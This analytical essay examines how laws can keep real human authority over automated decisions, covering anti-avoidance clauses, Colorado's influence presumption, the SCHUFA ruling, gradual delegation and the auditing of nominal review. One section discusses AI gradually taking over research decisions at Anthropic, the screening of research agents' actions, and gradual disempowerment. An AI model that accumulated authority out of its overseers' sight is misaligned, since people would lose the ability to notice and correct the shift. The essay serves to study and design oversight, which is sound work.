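Tax authorities have dealt with similar devices for decades, and many legislatures have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule. The British rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to an arrangement if a tax advantage was one of its main purposes and the arrangement is abusive, which means that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Contrived steps and the exploitation of gaps in the law count against the taxpayer. If the rule applies, the authority can tax the person as if the scheme had not worked.

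The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers because the tax authority must show that nobody could reasonably defend a scheme, rather than just consider it unreasonable itself. The authority must also first consult an independent advisory panel, and a court must take the panel's opinion into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against the taxpayers in a case where a company had rewarded people with gold bullion to avoid tax on their pay.

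In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach explained why an anti-abuse standard can be worth having despite its vagueness. Kaplow advises writing rules for common cases and leaving rare ones to a standard. But a rare transaction that the rules tax too lightly does not stay rare, because advisers start to sell it. An anti-abuse standard lets drafters write simple rules for ordinary transactions instead of steadily lengthening the rules to anticipate every odd arrangement.

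An equivalent clause for a benefits agency could let a tribunal disregard any arrangement in which officers sign off on claims without deciding them. The clause should test the arrangement's main effect instead of copying the purpose test. An effect test would cover a budget that leaves two officers with 12,000 claims, even though the budget's only purpose may be to save money.

### When principles override rules

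In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian regulatory scholar John Braithwaite argues that rules give more certainty than principles when conduct is simple and stable and little money depends on it. When conduct is complex and changing and large economic interests are at stake, Braithwaite argues that principles give more certainty, because detailed rules give people more to exploit. For such fields, Braithwaite prefers a binding principle illustrated by non-binding rules, so that someone who followed every rule could still be in breach.

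Some evidence from nursing homes supports the claim that principles can be more certain than detailed rules. American inspectors in the 1980s and 1990s worked with over 500 federal standards, many of them very specific. Australian inspectors had 31 broad ones, such as whether a home respected residents' privacy. Braithwaite and colleagues found that when two Australians assessed the same home separately, they nearly always agreed. American ratings were less consistent, partly because nobody can check 500 items in one visit and each inspector concentrated on different ones. The Australians also talked at length with residents, staff and each other about what the standards meant, which may explain their agreement as much as the breadth of the standards does.

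Deciding benefit claims doesn't seem to fit either of Braithwaite's types well. The claims are repetitive, which suits a rule, but the software and budget behind them keep changing, which suits a principle. A drafter could therefore keep a plain rule that the officer must read the claimant's evidence before refusing a claim, and put above it a principle for managers that the agency must run its system so that officers really decide.

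### Making the deployer prove it

A presumption is a more modest device that leaves the definition alone and changes who loses if nobody can prove what happened. In 2003, after Enron collapsed, American accounting standard-setters replaced the 3% test with, among other changes, a presumption that equity below 10% was too little unless the company could show otherwise. Equity of 10% or more could still be judged too little, so companies had less to gain by aiming for that number.

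Suppose hiring software influenced 70 of 100 rejections, but the evidence can show whether it did in only 40% of cases. If applicants must prove the influence, they succeed in 28 cases and the law misses the other 42. If the employer must disprove it, the law covers all 70, but it also mistakenly covers 18 of the 30 rejections the software didn't influence, because the employer can clear itself in only 12. Bearing the burden gives the employer a reason to keep better records. If these settle 90% of the cases where the software had no influence, the mistakes fall from 18 to three. The value of the records depends on whether the employer can fake them.

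Colorado has drafted a presumption of this kind. The attorney general may use presumptions, examples and objective indicators to clarify when software "materially influences" a decision under the state's 2026 act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two standards for comment. Both presumed influence if the software had produced something like a score or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker had reviewed that output or seen only data the software had screened, and the outcome was consistent with the output.

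The standards differed in how an organisation could rebut the presumption. Under the first, it had to show that the software's output had only a trivial or incidental effect, or that the decision-maker had not used it. Good evidence would be a judgement she recorded before seeing the output, or a fixed cut-off that the organisation always applied. Under the second, it had to show that the output was not a "substantial factor". It could do this by showing that the decision-maker had analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide.

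Take the landlord who rejects an applicant after his software recommends it, although he already knew about her unpaid rent. Both standards presume influence because the recommendation matches the result. He could probably rebut that presumption under the first standard if he had written down his decision before opening the software, or had always rejected people with that much debt. Under the second, he could probably rebut it by showing that he had examined her payment history himself, even after reading the recommendation, and that evidence is much easier to arrange afterwards.

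An interim draft on 6 October adopted the second standard. Crenshaw welcomed it for the US Chamber of Commerce but objected that the condition about consistent outcomes "penalizes accuracy". A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose the software and a reviewer who ignores it are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so most honest reviews would meet that condition. The Chamber wanted to remove it and judge reviews by the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. But that would return the burden of proof to the rejected applicant.

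The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that they presume that software influenced a decision when it produces a score or ranking and the "Deployer" (the organisation using it) reviews this before or during the decision. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, but she can't if she simply hires the top name on the list. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

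The adopted list of evidence includes whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review, a factor that neither of the August standards mentioned. This may be the most important phrase in the rules for an office like the benefits agency, because two officers with 84 seconds for each claim would find it very hard to show that they had enough time, however well trained they were. The rules also say that AI "may not assist" when a person reviews a decision at an applicant's request, so an organisation cannot use its software to help review a complaint about that software.

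None of this has had a measurable effect on conduct. The rules were not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December, and a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's challenge to the law. The National Law Review reports that the US Justice Department moved to join that case in April, its first such move against a state AI law. The legislature has since removed the discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot.

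### Registers and lists that someone can amend

Colorado's presumption helps only once somebody asks about a decision. A register of claimed exemptions makes companies disclose them before anyone asks. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a company that considers its listed system exempt to enter the system in an EU database before selling it. Since 2004, Britain has similarly required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to disclose them to the tax authority, which can then ask Parliament to close the gap.

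With a register, Wright and colleagues could have separated the employers that used a tool and claimed to be exempt from those that said nothing, and compared the reasons employers gave for similar tools. Registration also makes a false claim of exemption riskier, because a named person has to put it in writing. Honest companies have to do some paperwork. To reduce that paperwork, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the duty to register exempt systems, but the member states wanted to keep it.

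If the register reveals a gap, someone has to be able to close it quickly. If evaders need three months to find a new way round a list, the list works for three months in every twelve when an amendment takes nine months, and for three in every four when it takes one. In Britain, chemists slightly altered new synthetic drugs whenever Parliament banned one. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a substance for up to a year while experts assess it.

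A regulator that can add uses to a list can often remove them too. The Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list and remove those it finds no longer pose a significant risk. Drafters who worry about pressure from industry could let a regulator add entries but require a vote of the legislature to remove one.

### Who interprets the counter-clauses

A critic can fairly say that these clauses bring back the vagueness that precise definitions were supposed to remove. "Substantial factor", "main effect" and "time reasonably necessary" are standards that require judgment to apply. An agency that has followed every rule may still not know whether it has complied, and those with the most money at stake will pressure the people who decide.

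The uncertainty falls mainly on people looking for the least they can do, which is roughly what a drafter would want. A manager who wonders how few minutes of review would suffice has good reason to worry about an anti-avoidance clause, but an officer who reads each file and refuses a claim because of what she found there does not. The British tax rule limits the uncertainty further by requiring the authority to prove abuse, though this lets many doubtful schemes through. But as the research on accountants suggested, vagueness deters only people who expect somebody to examine what they do, so an anti-avoidance clause that the agency interprets for itself would be of very little use.

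Lobbying starts early, as it did in Colorado. CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology firms, sent its comments on 13 July, four weeks before the first draft appeared. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for the second standard, and the interim draft adopted it. Crenshaw then asked for further changes, and also reports that the department had promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Under that policy, an agency whose review became nominal unintentionally would face little risk of enforcement.

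Pressure also came from EPIC and its allies, who asked for stronger rules before an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. The adopted version kept a presumption of influence, although the Chamber had objected to its trigger, and says more about time than the August draft did. This result is fairly reassuring, but an attorney general who answers to voters and must publish drafts is easier to watch than most interpreters. A ministry that writes guidance for its own officers, for example, holds no hearing and receives no competing comments.

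### A clause for the benefits agency

A short clause can combine most of these devices:

1. Nobody acting for the agency may refuse, cut or stop a benefit unless an officer has decided to do so after reading the claimant's evidence.
2. If software ranked, scored or drafted the claim, the agency must prove from records made at the time that the officer read the evidence, had enough time and could have granted the claim. Until it does, it must pay.
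3. If the agency has neither granted nor refused a claim within 60 days, it has refused it.
4. Before using software that it considers exempt, the agency must publish what the software does and why the clause does not apply.
5. An arrangement breaches this clause if its main effect is to refuse claims without an officer's judgement.
6. An independent tribunal decides what this clause means.

The clause is affordable because it leaves approvals to the machine. If the agency refuses 30% of its 12,000 monthly claims, spending ten minutes on each refusal takes 600 hours a month, which requires five officers instead of the fifteen needed to read every claim. The clause also doesn't specify a review time that managers could treat as a target.

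A manager determined to keep only two officers has several options.

| Attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leave claims unanswered until people give up | Paragraph 3 turns the delay into a refusal, and the agency has to pay |
| Hire a contractor to make the decisions | Paragraph 1 covers anyone acting for the agency |
| Describe the ranking of claims as preparation | Paragraph 2 covers ranking under any name |
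| Give bonuses to officers who rarely change a draft | Paragraph 5 probably applies, if the tribunal learns of the bonuses |
| Record files as read while officers do other work | The records look correct, so the clause fails unless someone checks them |
| Let a chatbot discourage people from applying | There is no claim to refuse, though paragraph 4 makes the agency publish what the chatbot does |
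| Have a model recommend a lower income limit, and adopt it | The clause does not apply |

The defences also create problems. Under paragraph 3, an agency still waiting for a claimant's payslip on day 59 may refuse her to avoid paying automatically, when it would otherwise have waited another week. Officers may also approve doubtful claims because approval needs no records. The state would then pay people who do not qualify, and if a newspaper found some of them, the minister would have a good reason to repeal the clause. Letting the agency extend the deadline once, with the claimant's consent, would help when documents are late, and regular checks on a sample of approvals would help with the doubtful claims.

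The last attempt in the table is the hardest to stop. Suppose the model recommends lowering the income limit from €1,400 a month to €1,250, the minister signs the change without asking why, and 900 more people a month no longer qualify. An officer reads each file, takes as long as she needs, and correctly finds that the claimant earns too much. She could have granted the claim if the evidence had been different, so the agency passes every test in paragraph 2. A tribunal could extend paragraph 5 to the minister only by treating a general policy as an arrangement for refusing claims, which many judges would reasonably decline to do.

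## Can the consequential decision be located?

A model may choose a new income limit, which a minister signs and an officer then applies to refuse a claim after reading it carefully. The minister and the officer have both made decisions, but the model did more than either of them to determine that the claimant gets nothing. Bright lines, domain lists, process standards and open wording all depend on someone being able to identify the decision a person should be making. This is easy for a missile launch, but much harder when several stages together produce an outcome or when authority shifts in steps too small for anyone to notice.

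### Careful review of a few files

Suppose the benefits agency stops asking its two officers to sign everything. The AI still drafts an answer to all 12,000 claims, but it also ranks the claims by how uncertain its draft is, and the officers examine only the top 600. They have 28 minutes for each file, enough to read the evidence and telephone the claimant. An inspector watching them would probably be impressed. The ranking settles the other 11,400 claims, because the AI's drafts for those go out unread.

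The officers' experience would mislead them about how many errors they miss. If 240 drafts a month are wrong and the ranking puts 100 of those in the top 600, the officers correct one in six of the files they review and reasonably feel useful. The AI assigned high confidence to the other 140 wrong drafts, and no officer sees them unless a claimant complains.

Some lenders already divide the work in a similar way. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes a "traffic light" model in which a bank immediately approves or rejects applications whose risk falls within a set range, and analysts look at the unclear ones.

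*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) calls arrangements like these multi-stage profiling and identifies five complications for GDPR Article 22, which restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. One is that an organisation can provide adequate human input in general and none for particular people. The agency can truthfully say that its officers spend 28 minutes on a file, even though the claimant ranked 601st gets no human input. Another is that the law does not specify which step in the chain is the decision, which here could be the ranking, the draft or the letter.

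It is also unclear whether a stage counts as significant because it could harm someone or only when it does. Most of the 11,400 people may get their money, so if only actual harm counts, the ranking was significant only for those it harmed, and the agency cannot tell who they are when it runs the software. An early stage can also rule out a result no matter how well people work later, because the officers cannot correct a draft that never reaches them.

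The last complication is that focusing on the final step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this was perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to the final decision-maker. Even for the 600 claims they do examine, the officers start from the AI's draft and its assessment that the claim is doubtful. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases.

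### When a credit score is a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to try to locate the consequential decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

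If the lender's refusal was the only decision, OQ had no way to get her score explained. SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. To show that the score's effect was serious enough for Article 22, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Treating the score as mere preparation would have created a risk of circumvention.

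The Court's approach is a sensible answer to a hard case. Shortly before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* for a broad reading of "decision" that would include recommendations leading to a particular result. They acknowledged that this reading might leave the word "solely" with no effect, although courts try to give every word in a law some meaning. Under the Court's approach, "solely" still has an effect, but it applies to the stage that determines the result and not to the whole process.

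The weakness is that a score's status depends on how somebody else uses it. One bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the same score as a reason to ask for payslips. SCHUFA has then made a decision about the first bank's applicant and perhaps none about the second's. The Court did not need to say how often a bank must follow a score before the score plays a "determining" role, because "almost all cases" was enough. On the day of the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive on their own.

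### What followed SCHUFA

The law firm Michalsons explains that the case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exemption. The court had already expressed serious doubts about the obvious candidate, a provision that regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

Other authorities quickly applied the reasoning outside lending. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner said it could affect AI systems that sort job applications before a person sees them. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court used it in a dispute much like the benefits agency's. The public employment service had developed software that grouped jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and argued that its counsellors had the last word. The judges did not accept that this was enough, and sent the case back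 for a lower court to establish how far the software's result determined what the counsellors did.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

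So courts can locate a decision in an earlier automated step, at least where its result nearly always determines what happens next. For the 11,400 unread claims, the agency would have little chance of successfully arguing that its AI only prepares decisions. But the Austrian case also shows that this takes work, because a judge must investigate how office staff actually use the software. Where a result influences the outcome without determining it, Binns and Veale's pessimism still seems justified.

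### Delegations that add up

When a decision is made in stages, an investigator can at least list them. But authority can also shift through delegations that are each too trivial to investigate, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

Philosophers call this puzzle the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. If taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time must eventually leave a single grain that still counts as a heap. The agency's version starts with officers who read all 12,000 files and are plainly in control. If reading one file fewer never ends that control, then officers who read no files are in control too.

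Philosophers disagree about where this argument fails. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think a claim such as "the officers are in control" becomes less true by degrees. On either account the conclusion is false, even though nobody can name the file at which control ended. A norm applied to each step separately will therefore permit all of them.

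The same thing can happen to the quality of review. Suppose officers have a 90% chance of noticing a wrong refusal, and the AI takes over one more small task each month, such as summarising doctors' letters. If each change lowers the chance by 3% of its current value, the chance falls to about 30% after three years (0.9 × 0.97³⁶). A rule that examined only changes of 10% or more would never have applied. An effect threshold would not help much either, because the decision to have the AI summarise letters does not itself refuse anyone.

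The sorites explains why no single step looks like the breach, but not why people keep taking steps. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) offers several explanations. One step can lower the cost of the next. For example, once an agency has scanned its files so that software can rank them, automatic drafting costs almost nothing extra. People may also assume that a practice must be acceptable because it already exists. Because people have little time, they also tend to ignore changes that seem small compared with what happened last month.

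One of Volokh's mechanisms works even when everyone pays attention and nobody changes their mind. For example, a committee might be choosing among officers who decide alone, officers who sign the AI's drafts, and an AI that decides alone.

| Share of committee | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Officers alone | AI alone | Officers sign drafts |
| 30% | Officers sign drafts | Officers alone | AI alone |
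| 40% | AI alone | Officers sign drafts | Officers alone |

In a direct vote between the officers and full automation, 60% would keep the officers. But 70% would vote to move from officers alone to signed drafts, and 70% would then vote to move from signed drafts to the AI alone. The first group prefers full automation to signed drafts because it dislikes paying for signatures that mean nothing. The committee could still vote 60 to 40 to bring the officers back, unless the officers have taken other jobs by then.

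A slide is not inevitable. Volokh argues that people should ask which mechanism might operate in a particular case. A scandal over wrongly refused claims could also reverse several steps at once.

### A quarter of the research at Anthropic

AI companies may offer the clearest measurement of such a shift so far. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports 1% for March and adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

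A test for decisions made "solely" by AI would have found none in February or August. The domain lists in Europe and Colorado do not include the choice of which experiment to run, and no identifiable person loses a loan or a job because of it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Probably nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude should lead a quarter of the research. People made many separate choices about projects, and the company added them up afterwards.

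Checking individual actions would not have revealed the change either, because every action can pass a check while the choice of what to work on shifts from people to the model. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in the blog post that gave the estimate that it screens every action by its research agents before they carry it out. It counted more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. At one second each, a billion checks would occupy about 2,000 people full time, so software presumably does most of the screening.

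The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and the line between leading and collaborating requires judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence from inside the company had several plausible interpretations. But even if the estimate is off by ten percentage points, the change over six months is large. That change is not necessarily a loss of control, since people at the company can still redirect the work. A human-authority norm still faces a difficulty, because none of the usual tests would have prompted anyone to ask whether control had been lost.

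### Looking for causes instead of signatures

One remedy is to define a decision by what caused the outcome, no matter who signed it. The SCHUFA ruling did this for credit scores. Public Law Project (2023), a British legal charity, wanted Parliament to go further and require safeguards wherever automation plays a significant role, even if a person reviews the result.

The obvious objection is that almost everything plays some role in a decision. Davis and Schwemer discuss an imagined tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. It recommends nothing, but an official who sees five earlier refusals and no grants will probably lean towards refusing. If that tool makes a decision, an ordinary legal database may make one too. Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) point out in *EU AI Act and GDPR* that automated processing includes even simple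 rule-based algorithms. The chain of causes also has no natural starting point, since it includes the people who built the tool and the minister who cut the budget for officers.

Causes are easier to establish for a group than for one person. Each month the agency could pick 100 of the 11,400 low-ranked claims at random and have officers examine them without seeing the AI's draft. At 28 minutes each, this would take 47 hours, a sixth of the officers' time. With 140 errors among the unread claims, the officers should find about 15 in a year, enough to estimate roughly how many people the ranking leaves with a wrong answer. A regulator could use that estimate to decide whether the ranking matters, though it would not show whether a particular claimant was one of the 140.

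According to *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), employers must carry out an impact assessment for both partly and solely automated recruitment decisions, because both are high risk. Employers don't have to locate the decision before this duty applies. But an assessment doesn't put a person in charge, so it can only supplement a human-authority norm.

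### Filters and agendas

A norm could instead cover the stages that determine what people get to consider. Michael Levine and Charles Plott showed how much these stages can matter in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977). They belonged to a flying club that was choosing a new fleet of aircraft, and they designed the sequence of votes to lead members to the fleet the two of them preferred. The members cast every vote and chose that fleet, in large part because of the agenda.

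A minister who picks one of three benefit rates that a model has proposed is in the same position as the members. The ministry could require its own economists to prepare an option before they see the model's, and publish all the options with the minister's choice. That would not guarantee independent thought, but it would give the minister something to compare the model's proposals with.

A workable rule about filtering would cover only filters that can end a person's case with a decision against them. Without that limit, it would also cover spam filters, search engines and inbox sorting. Under the limited rule, an analyst at the bank with the traffic-light model would have to review the immediate rejections but not the immediate approvals.

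The model clause for the benefits agency already does this, because it forbids any refusal that an officer has not decided on after reading the evidence. If 3,600 of the 12,000 claims end in refusal, officers must read those 3,600 wherever the AI ranked them, though the ranking can still determine which files they open first. The rule applies to an outcome the claimant can recognise when the letter arrives, so nobody has to establish whether the "real" decision was the score, the ranking or the draft. This solves most of the problem of staged decisions about individuals, but it does not help with benefit rates or research agendas, because those decisions do not produce a letter to an individual.

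### Limits on the total

The natural remedy for accumulation is to limit the total share that people may delegate. British takeover rules similarly set a threshold, because an investor can acquire a company gradually and nobody could say which share gives her control. Anyone who reaches 30% of the votes must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders, and investors must disclose their holdings well before that. The 30% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and some investors stop just below it, but everyone knows what level to watch for.

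Decisions are harder to count than shares in a company. Officers who examine 600 of 12,000 claims decide 5% of them. If the agency also counts 6,000 changes of address that clerks approve, the human share rises to 37%, though nothing changes for claimants. A cap therefore needs a fixed definition of which decisions are included in the total, and it should count refusals separately from clerical work.

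The consequential decision is even harder to locate in research. Measuring the AI's share of the work by tasks, hours or computing power would give three different answers. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which makes it attractive for a limit that rivals would have to trust. But it is a poor measure of authority, because an agent that chooses the projects may use far less of it than the agents that carry them out. The result also depends on how work is classified. Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, but it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, and a different convention would have produced a higher number.

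A fixed ceiling also has the weakness Schelling found in all limits of degree, because a company that has reached 25% will ask why 30% would be much worse.

A better rule would make each threshold trigger a decision. A law or a company's charter could require a named body to publish the share and vote on it whenever it passes 10%, 25% or 50%. If the vote failed, delegation would return to the previous level. Reaching 26% would not breach the rule, but failing to hold the vote would, and outsiders could easily see whether the vote had taken place. On Anthropic's figures, such a rule would have required two votes between February and August.

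A board could approve each increase as casually as an officer signs a draft, especially if its competitors are delegating more. A rise from 24% to 25% in a month gives the board very little to discuss, so the papers for the vote should also compare the current share with the share when the rule began.

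## Can human control be checked from outside?

If a board votes whenever the AI's share of the work passes a threshold, anyone can inspect the minutes, but nobody can tell from them whether the members gave the vote any thought. An officer's signature on a refused claim doesn't show whether she considered the claim, either. Personnel files can confirm that she has the training and authority that the legal tests of human involvement require, but not that she ever uses that authority. If outsiders cannot tell real control from nominal review, an agency can claim real control while paying staff only for the time it takes to sign.

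### Forty-one policies and one assumption

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of those seven gives a standard for deciding whether human input is meaningful in a particular case.

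Green mainly objects that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain people the software had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green argues that when people can't oversee a system well, requiring them to do so can cause harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and leaves a junior official to take the blame. There are exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

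Some regulators now share these doubts. TechDispatch (2025), published by the EU's data-protection supervisor, lists several mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system.

### Experiments on reviewers

An older experiment shows how badly review can fail. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals,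 in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

More recent experiments have had more mixed results. The European Commission tested about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, but the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Their frequent disagreement with the AI did not help prevent discrimination.

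People can also trust the machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Only 3.9% of the cadets and 9.0% of the public followed wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but did not seem more willing to accept good advice.

To save effort, an agency might send people only the cases on which its AI is least confident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such test items, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, where an agency would most need an independent opinion, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

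The most encouraging result comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. Each year, the county's main trial court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for judgment against people, most of whom never responded to the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it. The students who used it were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 6.0% more accurate. The gains were largest on requirements that take a long search through the documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of an AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists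 overseeing it usually noticed them, and using the AI with their oversight led to fewer errors overall.

These results do not support Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, at least not for every task. The results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. A law student can click on a citation and read the clause, while Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category that they could check only against their own reading of the image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The Los Angeles students had more time than court staff do, so their results probably show what reviewers can achieve in good conditions.

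### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-known accusation of nominal review concerns much simpler software. In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna's policies do not cover. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

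Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after the company refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and runs only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching rather than AI, and says its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said the directors looked at the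 procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

This defence has some merit, because a doctor does not need a patient's full history to see that a code is missing from a list. But a doctor who only confirms the mismatch has not considered whether this patient needed the test, and patients say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors kept that promise by using the software. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected this reading of the plan, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not be overseeing the algorithm,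 and let a claim proceed under the California rule that reserves such refusals for clinicians. SB 1120 later extended that rule explicitly to software, but on the judge's reading the older version may already have covered it.

The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. It also shows how little patients can see of how their claims are handled. Cigna submitted a medical officer's statement that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to contradict the statement, so they could not sue over the use of the software.

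By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish their arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action in March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. Three years after the first complaint, no court had decided how carefully anyone reviewed these claims. That delay is a good reason to want a check that does not depend on litigation.

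### Time per case

Time per case is the easiest thing to audit, because software can log when an officer opens a file and when she signs. A very short time is good evidence that the review was nominal, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of real review, because an officer can leave the file open while she answers her email.

An auditor also needs to know how long proper review takes. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, in which they must verify over a dozen requirements in roughly 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues trained research assistants to check similar requirements carefully, and the assistants took 14.1 minutes on average. The researchers also found that 4% of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment contained defects that should have prevented it altogether. No AI was involved in those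 judgments, so hurried review by people alone is also a poor baseline. A regulator could use the same method to set a benchmark for benefit claims and treat review times far below it as grounds for an investigation.

Managers already measure how long reviews take, but usually to shorten them. A later ProPublica story, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled that colleagues complained they could not do a good job in that time. A control definition could prohibit speed targets for reviewers. An auditor can find such targets in a spreadsheet more easily than she can detect inattention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the machine should not harm the careers of reviewers who work under such targets.

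### Override rates

The override rate is the share of the AI's answers that reviewers change. An override rate of 1% could mean that the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewers catch every error. It could also mean that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewers catch one error in ten, or that they change 1% of answers at random.

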